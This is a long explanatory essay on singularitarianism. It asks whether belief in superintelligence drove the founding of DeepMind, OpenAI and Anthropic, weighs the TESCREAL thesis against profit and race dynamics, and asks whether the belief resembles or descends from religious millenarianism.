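The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres still use the old word "singularitarianism". It is the S in TESCREAL, their acronym for seven ideologies that they treat as one bundle, and rationalism is the R. One respondent to the 2024 survey described their own politics as "TESCREAL with Reactionary Characteristics".

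## Did the belief drive the race to build superhuman AI?

The belief helped start the race. People who expected superintelligence founded or funded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. When the first two were founded, most investors and researchers thought the goal was fanciful. But much of the technology came from research with more ordinary aims, and by 2026 the leading companies had enough commercial reasons to continue even without the belief.

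### How DeepMind found its first investor

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, was an early backer of the Singularity Institute. In 2006 he offered $100,000 to match donations to it. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, he also funded its conference, the Singularity Summit.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg already knew the institute's circle, and in 2008 he had disagreed with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias about strategy. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine history of the company, reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Summit. In his talk there he said that AI researchers should copy the brain's software instead of its hardware, for example the way it learns by replaying experiences during sleep, but his main reason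 for coming was to get a minute with Thiel.

Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel, according to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which covers Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about Hassabis. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess and had prepared a remark about it. At a party at Thiel's house, he brought up the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same but have different strengths. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he later said in a New York Times report that Business Insider quotes. Thiel met the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

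DeepMind got its first investor through a singularitarian conference and Yudkowsky's introduction, but Thiel may have cared more about returns than about superintelligence. He encouraged the partners at his firm, Founders Fund, to make improbable bets because these bring the greatest returns, according to Shortform's (2026) summary of an interview with Mallaby. DeepMind was such a bet, since most people then saw AI as a dead end. By late 2012 he had stopped investing in it because it was too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book. If he had mainly wanted a superintelligence, AI's growing popularity would probably not have put him off.

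### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said it is "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014". Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start a project to build AGI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how superhuman AI might emerge and threaten humanity, came out that year. Fisher and Severini list Altman, Thiel, Bill Gates and Elon Musk among those who endorsed it.

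Musk was afraid of what Google might do with DeepMind, which it had bought in 2014. In the summer of 2015 he fell out with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who was much less worried about machines replacing people. A few weeks later Musk had a dinner with Altman and several researchers that led to the founding of OpenAI, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023). The newspaper found it paradoxical that the people who say they fear AI most often try hardest to build it.

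In a February 2023 Twitter post, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, Altman wrote that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have exaggerated, because Yudkowsky had been criticising AI companies like OpenAI, and Altman was partly taunting him by saying he had hastened what he most feared. But the claim about DeepMind matches Mallaby's account. If Altman is right, Yudkowsky's warnings helped lead to the launch of OpenAI, which Yudkowsky thinks badly damaged humanity's chances of survival.

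Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it paid too little attention to safety. Many of the founders and several early investors had ties to effective altruism, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, led the first investment round in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company in 2025.

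Dario Amodei, her brother and Anthropic's chief executive, has distanced himself from the word "singularity". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he rejected the idea that a superior AI would transform the world within seconds or days, since it would still have to wait for experiments and for people. But he thought powerful AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. He shares the belief that superhuman AI will transform the world, but expects this to take longer than the most extreme believers do.

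Page personally hired Kurzweil, the most famous singularitarian, who started at Google at the end of 2012 and now has the title "AI Visionary". His team worked on language, including Gmail's suggested replies. But Google had set up its main deep-learning group before he arrived. Other Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 while working on translation. Kurzweil's job is therefore weak evidence that the belief shaped Google's research, though it is good evidence of what interested Page.

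### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, make a much stronger claim. In a paper drafted in 2023 and published in *First Monday* in 2024, they asked which ideologies drive the race to build AGI. According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they read texts by the leading figures, used investigative reporting to follow money between organisations, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

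Their answer was a bundle of seven ideologies, each of which Torres described in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, 2023).

| Ideology | Main idea, according to Torres | Place in the bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to turn humans into superior "posthumans" | The "backbone" |
| Extropianism | Perpetual progress and self-transformation | The first organised transhumanist movement |
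| Singularitarianism | The singularity will help to bring about a utopia of abundance | A variant of transhumanism |
| Cosmism | Merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel, a former Extropian, wrote its modern manifesto |
| Rationalism | Make people better at reasoning, so that they can build this future | Transhumanists started it |
| Effective altruism | Work out how to do the most good | Applies rationalist methods to ethics |
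| Longtermism | What matters most is the huge number of people who could live in the far future | The "galaxy brain" on top |

Gebru and Torres find that the seven ideologies have four things in common: a shared history and membership, a belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes that go back to eugenics, and great influence, which billionaires have paid for. They accept that many people who work on AGI may not know how close they are to these ideas, but maintain that the ideas still drive the race. Torres goes further in *TESCREAL*, a later encyclopedia entry, writing that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia".

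Gebru and Torres also raise an objection to AGI that doesn't depend on anyone's ideology and is a serious problem for the companies trying to build it. They consider any such attempt unsafe because nobody can write a full set of tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays, by contrast, because they know what it is for.

### Do the seven ideologies belong together?

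The shared history is the best-supported part of the thesis. Many of the same people moved from the Extropians' mailing list to SL4, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Bostrom was an Extropian and a transhumanist, helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that for years shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Even the name of the industry's goal, "artificial general intelligence," comes from this circle. Legg suggested the term to Goertzel, who made it popular with a 2007 book. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a conversation with Torres, Gebru said that reading Goertzel had convinced her the link was direct, because he wanted AGI to create posthumans.

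Torres is less careful about who belongs. The 2023 article first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later as anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. Suppose Ana reads LessWrong and gives to a malaria charity that effective altruists recommend, but has no wish to live for ever or leave the Earth. She counts only under the second definition. Evidence that people like Bostrom want to fill the universe with digital minds doesn't show what people like Ana want. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist.

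In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan objects that the bundle groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen blames those who delay AI for the deaths of people it could have saved. Brennan concedes that the two men share some unusual assumptions: that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future, that this future will soon get very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

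When Religion News Service put these objections to Torres in May 2026, Torres replied that "family disputes can be vicious" but that the people in them share almost everything else. Torres argued that effective altruists and accelerationists disagree mainly about timing, and that both want to colonise space and build a civilisation across many galaxies. Brennan replied that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many people in AI safety expect it to kill everyone or make them immortal.

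Brennan's comparison suggests a limit to the thesis. A shared belief in elections explains why Americans vote, but not who wins. The bundle may likewise explain why so many people in Silicon Valley argue about superintelligence, but if it leads Andreessen to want faster development and Yudkowsky to want a ban, something else must explain why companies build superintelligence. Torres has supported a moratorium on AI research, so on policy they are closer to Yudkowsky than either is to Andreessen.

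Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the thesis is "highly polemical" and leaves out the many strands of AI's history that don't fit. Torres answered that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder" and that more and more people are using the framework. The framework's popularity is no evidence against Lazar's point about history, which matters because AI researchers were trying to match human intelligence long before the Extropians existed. The organisers of the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name hoped to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence.

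### How strong is the link with eugenics?

Gebru and Torres connect the bundle with eugenics, first through its ancestry. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres also argue that transhumanism is itself a kind of eugenics. "First wave" eugenicists tried to improve the population over generations by controlling who had children, while those in the "second wave" hope to use genetic engineering and other technology to improve people within a single generation.

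The ancestry is real, but it doesn't settle what later transhumanists want. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed correlation and regression, which machine-learning researchers use, including those who study bias. Supporters of the second wave call it "liberal" because parents and patients would choose for themselves. Torres predicts that in practice it would restrict people's freedom. That could be right, for example if employers came to expect enhanced workers, but hardly anyone has tried such a policy.

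The evidence about attitudes is more damaging. In the 1990s Bostrom wrote in an email to the Extropians' list that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He repudiated the email in 2023, but Torres objects that Bostrom apologised for a racial slur in it without withdrawing the claim. Bostrom has also listed, among the threats to humanity's future, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children. Torres cites a former effective altruist who says leaders of that movement tested a scoring system that took points off members with an IQ below 120.

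These cases show that some prominent members held ugly views or ranked people by intelligence, but not that such views caused anyone to try to build AGI. Gebru's best example of a direct connection is Goertzel, who doesn't run any of the leading companies. Altman comes closer, since he has written that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". Yudkowsky, however, wants to stop the race and use the time to enhance humans.

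### Would the race have happened anyway?

Profit is the most obvious rival explanation. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) reports that revenue from the most advanced models grew by over 400% in a year. It forecasts that AI investment in 2026 will exceed the yearly output of one of the world's 30 largest economies. That is hundreds of billions of dollars, well over 100,000 times what Thiel put into DeepMind. Few of the people investing such sums can be singularitarians, and they don't need to be, because they can expect a return from software that writes code and answers customers.

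Altman's private messages show the same motive. In October 2022 he told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as good as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before a rival, Stability, did. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, published the passage in 2026 after it came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. GPT-3 was more than two years old by then, so Altman was protecting a market, not trying to reach superintelligence first. In *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'*, Sample (2026) reports that Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, blames the same commercial pressure for the rush to release products before anyone understands their flaws.

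Cheaper computing made all this possible. In 2012 Ilya Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton used two video-game graphics cards to train AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs far better than its competitors. That December Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and the young DeepMind bid against each other for the three men's tiny company, and Google won with $44 million. So large companies were competing for AI talent three years before OpenAI existed. Governments joined in later. In 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

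Each explanation accounts for something that the others leave out.

| Explanation | What it explains well | What it explains badly |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in superintelligence | Why a few founders aimed at AGI in 2010 and 2015, with nothing to sell | Why investors spend hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026 |
| Profit | The size of today's spending and the hurry to release products | Why DeepMind chose a goal that most investors thought hopeless |
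| Cheaper computing and better methods | Why progress came after 2012 and not in 1990 | Why companies tried to build one machine for every task |
| National competition | Export controls and government support | Why the race began between private companies, several of them in one city |

Part of the national and commercial competition was also a reaction to companies whose founders believed in AGI. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and the following year it beat the Chinese champion, Ke Jie. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called these matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into a space race. Google had announced chatbots in 2020 and 2021 but kept them from the public until the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT forced it to hurry.

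These cases suggest that the belief mainly affected when the race began and what its participants were trying to build. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, Google and Baidu would still have had the chips, the data and a reason to use them. They might have spent more years on separate programs for translation, advertising and photographs, though nobody can say how many.

In 2023 Torres accepted that Microsoft and Google want profit but called the bundle of ideologies "no less integral" to the race. That claim is defensible for the period when AGI had few backers and no customers, but much harder to defend for 2026. In The Daily's *Inamori Center's Émile Torres warns about tech billionaires' ideologies*, Torres said that these ideologies drive projects such as Stargate, OpenAI's huge programme of data centres, but Stargate also needs lenders, chipmakers and paying users.

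### What if everyone thinks it is inevitable?

Fisher and Severini describe how the belief could still drive the race, even among people who fear the result. If powerful people are convinced that someone will soon build AGI, they have a strong reason to build it first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

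Suppose, for example, that the head of a laboratory puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if her team builds the first superintelligence, 20% if a less careful rival does, and zero if nobody does. She assumes that her team would finish first if it tried. Whether her team should try then depends on how likely the rival is to go ahead without her.

| Chance that the rival builds it if she doesn't | Danger if she holds back | Danger if she builds | Safer choice |
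|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 10% | Hold back |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | No difference |
| 90% | 18% | 10% | Build |

Thinking that the race will go on without her is enough reason for her to join it, even if she isn't greedy and doesn't love machines. Once she joins, her rivals have more reason to think it would go on without them. Each of them may also consider their own team the careful one, and they can't all be right. If racing raises the danger to 25% no matter who wins, they will all have made the world less safe by trying to protect it.

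This fits reports of the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. It also explains how people can fear a machine and still build it, which the TESCREAL thesis does not explain on its own. But Fisher and Severini study arguments, not decisions, so they can't show how much the belief influenced any company's decisions compared with salaries, share prices and curiosity. Companies that don't think AGI is inevitable will also race if they expect a rival's chatbot to take their customers.

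The belief in inevitability is common among people who run AI companies. In 2021 Altman wrote of "Moore's Law for everything" and a future that was wonderful and "unstoppable". Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, avoids the word "singularity", but Fisher and Severini find the old argument in his book *The Coming Wave* that the growth of computing power is one case of a wider exponential growth that nobody can stop.

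Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked for such claims in 14 texts that AI executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025. He labelled individual sentences and compared the number expressing excessive trust in technology with the number expressing doubt about it. The most enthusiastic texts combined promises of utopia with claims that progress was inevitable, and in many texts, risks were mentioned only to propose more technology as the answer. But the writers disagreed widely, and their views moved further apart after ChatGPT came out, which counts against treating them as a single ideological bloc. Because one person labelled only 14 texts, the finding is a rough guide to what executives write, and it can't show what they privately believe.

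Expert surveys can make the belief look more independent of singularitarian arguments than it is. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on polls of experts, who expected human-level AI by about the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised, and that only 31% of the people asked had replied. Many respondents had probably already met singularitarian ideas, so the polls partly measured the influence of the arguments Bostrom had set aside.

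### Who wants speed, and who wants a halt?

The people who inherited the belief now disagree mainly about how dangerous a superintelligence would be and whether anyone can stop others from building it.

| Group | View of the danger | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Near-certain extinction with today's methods | A worldwide halt |
| Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit | Serious but avoidable | A six-month pause in 2023, and since 2025 a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe |
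| The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic | Serious but manageable | To build it themselves, with safeguards |
| Effective accelerationists | Low, or less important than progress | To build it as fast as possible, with little regulation |

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", began as a reply to effective altruism and partly as a parody of it. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, is its best-known advocate. Its followers think the real danger to civilisation is going too slowly. According to Religion News Service, an early e/acc website declared "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure" and promised instead to preserve "the light of technocapital".

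Much of this repeats what Yudkowsky believed around 2000, before he concluded that humanity's successor would probably be worthless. He never claimed that biology was what mattered, so the accelerationists don't answer his argument by saying they don't mind losing biological humans.

Andreessen gave the movement money and fame. In October 2023 he published a 5,200-word "techno-optimist manifesto" claiming that "We are being lied to" about technology (Fortune, 2023). For a time his Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList". But if Brennan is right that Andreessen expects AI's effects to be on the scale of the internet's, he rejects the claim that superhuman AI will change everything, and so is not a singularitarian. An investor can want fewer rules for AI companies just because he owns shares in them.

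The split also affects rationalists' social lives. Brennan, who has friends at Anthropic and friends who think Anthropic is part of the problem, told Religion News Service about parties where half the guests believe the other half are driving humanity to extinction.

### How did the language reach companies and governments?

In June 2025, twelve years after the Singularity Institute dropped "Singularity" from its name, Altman published a blog post titled *The Gentle Singularity*. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote, adding that so far it was much less strange than people might have expected. He described scientists' use of AI to work faster as an early, "larval" form of machines improving themselves. He expected people to get used to each new wonder, so that the change would look steep beforehand and flat in hindsight.

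Altman took the horizon from Vinge, self-improvement from Good, and the smooth exponential curve from Kurzweil. Yudkowsky had complained in 2007 about people who mixed these three schools together. The mixture suits a company because it describes a singularity that has already begun, which gives investors a reason to hurry, but is gentle enough that the public has no reason to panic. Altman mentioned the danger and wanted researchers to solve alignment before making superintelligence cheap and widely available, but he didn't say what his company would do if they failed.

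Other companies have taken up the word "superintelligence", which sounds more technical. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence. The Information reported that he sought investors for it without a business plan. In 2025 Meta named its main AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Suleyman.

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that such talk gives companies power by turning questions about warehouse workers, surveillance and biased software into questions about a hypothetical future mind. He says it also casts the people who build AI as humanity's reluctant guardians, who need a great deal of money and very little regulation. The claim about diverted attention is plausible, since politicians have limited time, but the claim about guardians fits the record less well.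 O'Sullivan himself notes that President Biden's order of October 2023 put its strictest demands on the developers of the largest models. Yudkowsky's warnings are also more extreme than any company's, and his proposal would shut down those companies' main business.

Governments first treated the subject as a danger. In May 2023 Hinton, Altman and hundreds of others signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the alarm bells about AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it" and proposed steps towards global rules. Fisher and Severini think he mistook one side of a dispute for the general view of experts. Britain set up a taskforce on the most advanced models that year.

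On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the order did not use the word as the believers do. The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in November that it left the legal definition of AI unchanged. The official term therefore covers a spam filter as well as a machine that outthinks every human, and officials can use it without expecting such a machine to exist.

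## Is singularitarianism a religion?

Singularitarianism has a lot in common with religious movements whose members expect God to transform the world soon. But very few singularitarians worship anything, and they expect engineers to bring about the change. Critics who call the belief a religion often fail to separate three questions: whether it resembles religion, whether it came from religion, and whether either would make it less likely to be true. The belief could be correct even if it resembles Christianity and descends from it.

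### Who makes the comparison?

The best-known comparison to religion is a joke about the rapture, when many American evangelicals believe Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. In *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, the science writer John Horgan credited the novelist Ken MacLeod with calling the singularity "the rapture for nerds". Horgan called it "a religious rather than a scientific vision" in a passage that The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008) reprinted. He found the yearning behind it understandable, but wanted scientists and engineers to work on problems such as poverty and climate change instead.

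Horgan also had an objection unrelated to religion. *The consciousness conundrum* reports that brain specialists found the enthusiasts naive about the brain's complexity. One of them, the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, pointed out that every brain is unique and constantly changes. If he was right that this makes brains very hard to copy, there is reason to doubt some of Kurzweil's forecasts, whatever people's motives for believing them.

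In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2010) compared the popular books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec in detail with ancient Jewish and Christian texts, such as the Book of Revelation.

| | Ancient apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the world | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies limit what minds can learn, and then die |
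| What will put it right | God, according to a fixed plan | Evolution and technology, whose progress is inevitable |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | Cyberspace, and in time a universe that thinks |
| The new body | A glorified, angelic one | A machine that runs a copy of the person's mind |
| The dead | God raises them | Future minds recreate them as simulations |

Geraci named this set of beliefs "Apocalyptic AI". He also called it an "authentic fake", a term for practices that are fraudulent as religion but still build communities and give life meaning, as religion does. Kurzweil makes the comparison easy by describing his work as a "spiritual quest" and writing of the need for a new religion.

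The parallels are close, but several of them concern copying minds into machines and recreating the dead, and a person can expect superhuman AI without expecting either. Kevin Warwick, another writer on Geraci's list, thought people would add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

Journalists and essayists have returned to the question in the past two years. In *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, the New York Times reporter Cade Metz (2025) called Lighthaven, the rationalists' conference venue in Berkeley, a "temple". The rationalist blogger Zack M. Davis told Metz in person that this was editorialising in a news article (*My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, ZMD 2025). *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (Shullenberger 2026), published in the Washington Post, described the rivalry between Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business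 as a feud between splinter sects. Émile Torres, who regards the whole TESCREAL bundle as a secular religion, told Religion News Service that those who fear AI and those who want to speed it up are in a "clash of eschatologies", meaning rival doctrines about how the world will end.

In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, a 2023 essay for The Economist, the political scientist Henry Farrell compared the dispute to an older one. Two centuries ago, the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon proposed a religion of progress with Isaac Newton as its chief saint and a 21-member "Council of Newton" in charge. His followers soon split into quarrelling sects. Farrell also counted 113 uses of "we believe" in Marc Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto, which he compared to a creed.

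Some of these comparisons stretch the evidence. In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Kahn (2026) interprets Elon Musk's remark that "Money won't matter in 2036" as a vision of the end times, like the lion lying down with the lamb, rather than as an economic prediction. Musk's remark may well be foolish, or a sales pitch, but anyone will be able to check in 2036 whether people still need money.

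### Does it meet the definition?

The historian Norman Cohn, who studied medieval apocalyptic movements, called a movement millenarian if its members expect supernatural powers to save them as a group, soon and suddenly, and to transform life on this earth completely. The table applies his definition to three cases.

| Feature | Kurzweil | Yudkowsky around 2000 | Rationalists today |
|---|---|---|---|
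| Soon and sudden | Soon, around 2045, but by steady exponential growth | Yes | Median date of 2040 on LessWrong, with disagreement about how sudden |
| Total | Yes, including an end to ageing | Yes, including an end to death and poverty | Yes, for better or worse |
| On this earth | Begins here and spreads through space | Begins here | Begins here |
| For the faithful as a group | No, for people in general | No, for everyone | No, everyone shares the outcome |
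| By supernatural power | No, by technology | No, by a machine that people build | No |
| Salvation | Expected | Expected, though not guaranteed | Uncertain, and MIRI expects extinction |

Singularitarianism most resembles religion in the completeness of the change it promises, which few political programmes match. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of a critical book by Adam Becker, Farrell (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's hopes for "[p]erfect health, immortality" and a life better than a mansion with robot servants for everyone.

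Cohn's definition fits singularitarianism much less well on the question of who benefits. In 2008 Yudkowsky complained about reporters who wrote that singularitarians expect to go to a technological heaven while unbelievers stay behind. He said he had never met a singularity enthusiast who thought so. He called the mistake pattern completion, because people who have decided that the singularity is a kind of rapture fill in the missing details from the Christian rapture. His principle of Globalism, that all of humanity would share the same fate, ruled the idea out.

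Moravec's prediction more closely resembles the rapture. In his book *Robot*, he wrote that humans who "dally too long on slow Earth" might find that more advanced beings have taken their matter and energy for other purposes. But the people who lose out in his account are those who upgrade late, so an unbeliever who upgraded in time would be safe.

No version in the table involves a supernatural power. People would have to build the superintelligence, and they could fail or decide not to. This difference matters in practice because an engineer can test claims about the cost of computing, unlike claims about God's plan.

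Present-day rationalists also lack any assurance of salvation. According to The Nerd Reich's *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley*, Metz himself reported their view that AI can deliver a better life "if it doesn’t destroy humanity first". Gilman (2026) writes in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of extinction this decade above 10%. The righteous survive the destruction in religious apocalypses, but nobody would survive the extinction Hubinger considers possible.

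Later scholars have loosened Cohn's definition. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), an entry in a scholarly dictionary of such movements, includes secular movements and describes several types that the religion scholar Catherine Wessinger identified. Kurzweil fits the "progressive" type, in which people work to remove suffering and gradually perfect society. Many rationalists fit the "avertive" type, in which people believe that a great catastrophe is coming but that the right human response can prevent it and even bring about collective salvation.

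But the broader the definition, the less it helps to show whether a movement is religious. Strands of Marxism meet it, and so would a campaigner who thinks a disarmament treaty could prevent nuclear war and begin a lasting peace. CenSAMM also warns that people have used millenarian language to discredit political opponents as fanatics.

### Did it come from religion?

Geraci thinks so. He attributes the belief in transcendent machines to the "pervasive" influence of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic ideas in Western culture. His evidence is partly the resemblance between the beliefs and partly a contrast with Japan, where Buddhism and Shinto allow objects to be sacred. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. In 1928 some people offered prayers to a golden automaton built to celebrate the emperor's accession. The engineer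 Masahiro Mori has written that robots have the potential for buddhahood. Japanese people could welcome robots into ordinary life without any promise that machines would free them from their bodies.

This is evidence that religion affects how people receive robots. It is weaker evidence about where the forecasts came from, because Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and Geraci himself says the comparison needs much more data.

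A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of whether the singularity came from Christianity offered another explanation for the resemblance. Nearly everyone fears death and would like to see lost relatives again, so a prophet and an engineer could each promise an escape from death and a reunion with the dead without one having copied the other. The other side replied that Yudkowsky and Hanson grew up surrounded by Christian ideas about the end of the world, even if they rejected them, and that their familiarity with those ideas, together with the similarity between the beliefs, is some evidence of influence.

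Whether singularitarianism is a religion probably depends on which part of the belief is in question. I. J. Good's 1965 argument needs only the premise that designing machines is an intellectual task, and it doesn't involve resurrection or paradise. The hope of defeating death through science is older. The eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet held it, and some historians think the Enlightenment's idea of progress was itself a secular version of the Christian one. The futurist John Smart compares his own forecast to the ideas of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who expected human minds to join together and unite with God.

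Religion may explain why the idea became popular better than it explains why the idea was invented. New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026) quotes another New York Times article by Metz, in which Jeremy Nixon, who co-founded a San Francisco house for AI programmers, says he has met a generation of scientists who shunned religion in favour of technology. Many had grown up with books like Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion*. For them, AI may have filled a gap left by religion. But interest varied even among people who build robots. In a survey by Geraci, 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one "Apocalyptic AI" book. When he visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims.

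### Would that make it false?

A belief can resemble a religious doctrine, or have a religious origin, and still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". Some astronomers distrusted the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. In the 1960s, radio astronomers found the faint radiation that such a beginning should have left behind, and most of the doubters accepted the theory.

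A critic therefore needs a further argument connecting religion with error. The most convincing one is that people tend to examine a claim less carefully when they want it to be true, so a belief that meets a deep wish needs more checking. Horgan, who was 54 with grey hair and a bad knee, wrote that he "would love to believe" in the singularity. Kurzweil has more at stake than most. He will be 97 in 2045 if he lives that long, and he hopes to recreate his dead father.

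An example with invented numbers shows how much a wish to believe should matter. Suppose Ana gives the singularity a 10% chance, then learns that a thoughtful friend has become convinced of it. Without a wish to believe, the friend might have had a 50% chance of being convinced if the claim were true and a 5% chance if it were false. His opinion is then ten times as likely if the claim is true, so Ana should raise her estimate to about 53%. But if he longs to live forever, those chances might be 60% and 40%. His opinion is then only one and a half times as likely if the claim is true, so she should raise her estimate to about 14%.

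The calculation discounts the friend's opinion but not his reasons. If he shows Ana measurements of how fast AI is improving, she can check them herself, and they are equally strong evidence whoever collected them. To this extent, Yudkowsky was right when he replied to Horgan that nobody can forecast facts by psychoanalysing people.

Wishes can also work against the belief. Yudkowsky told Scientific American that he was struggling against "a sense of eternal normality", the feeling that the present civilisation is all that makes sense and will surely last. Few people want to die in an AI catastrophe, so wishful thinking is a poor explanation for MIRI's forecast. Its staff might still enjoy being the few who understand the danger. That is a reason to check their arguments, though the wish to feel this way is much weaker than the wish to live for ever.

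The sociologist James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, used the religious comparison to improve forecasts instead of dismissing them. Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, argued that revolutionary socialism and fascism had the same impulses as religious millenarianism, though they claimed to rest on science or the nation. In *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, he proposed that people who know the typical errors of such movements can separate a sound estimate of risk from its cultural baggage. Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, lists four of these errors:

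- Utopian optimism, or expecting wonders without considering the risks.
- Apocalyptic pessimism, or overestimating the chance of disaster.
- Fatalist passivity, or treating the outcome as fixed.
- Messianism, or relying on a chosen few to save everyone.

Hughes accused the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, of messianism because a handful of people planned to build a machine that would protect humanity from all the other machines. The charge was fair then, but it fits less well now that MIRI is asking governments for a treaty. MIRI is also nearly certain that present methods will lead to extinction, which leaves it open to a charge of pessimism. Altman's description of the future as "unstoppable" is a good example of fatalism.

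A forecast can have these faults and still point to a real danger. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that the philosopher Toby Ord's claims about AI are more like those of some evangelicals than those of climate scientists. Even so, it concludes that AI poses a very real risk to humanity.

### Do believers rely on faith?

In 2012 the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues argued that belief in the singularity is "fideistic", meaning that it rests on faith and not on reasons. Their argument had four steps:

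1. The singularity, like the miracles in the Christian creeds, is an event of great importance that nobody alive has seen and that lies far away in time.
2. A rational person believes in such an event only because of a deductive proof from certain premises or a strong argument from evidence.
3. Believers in the singularity have neither. The philosopher David Chalmers's version, for example, starts from the premise that human-level AI will eventually exist. This is not certain, because human minds might be able to compute things that no ordinary computer can.
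4. So they believe on faith.

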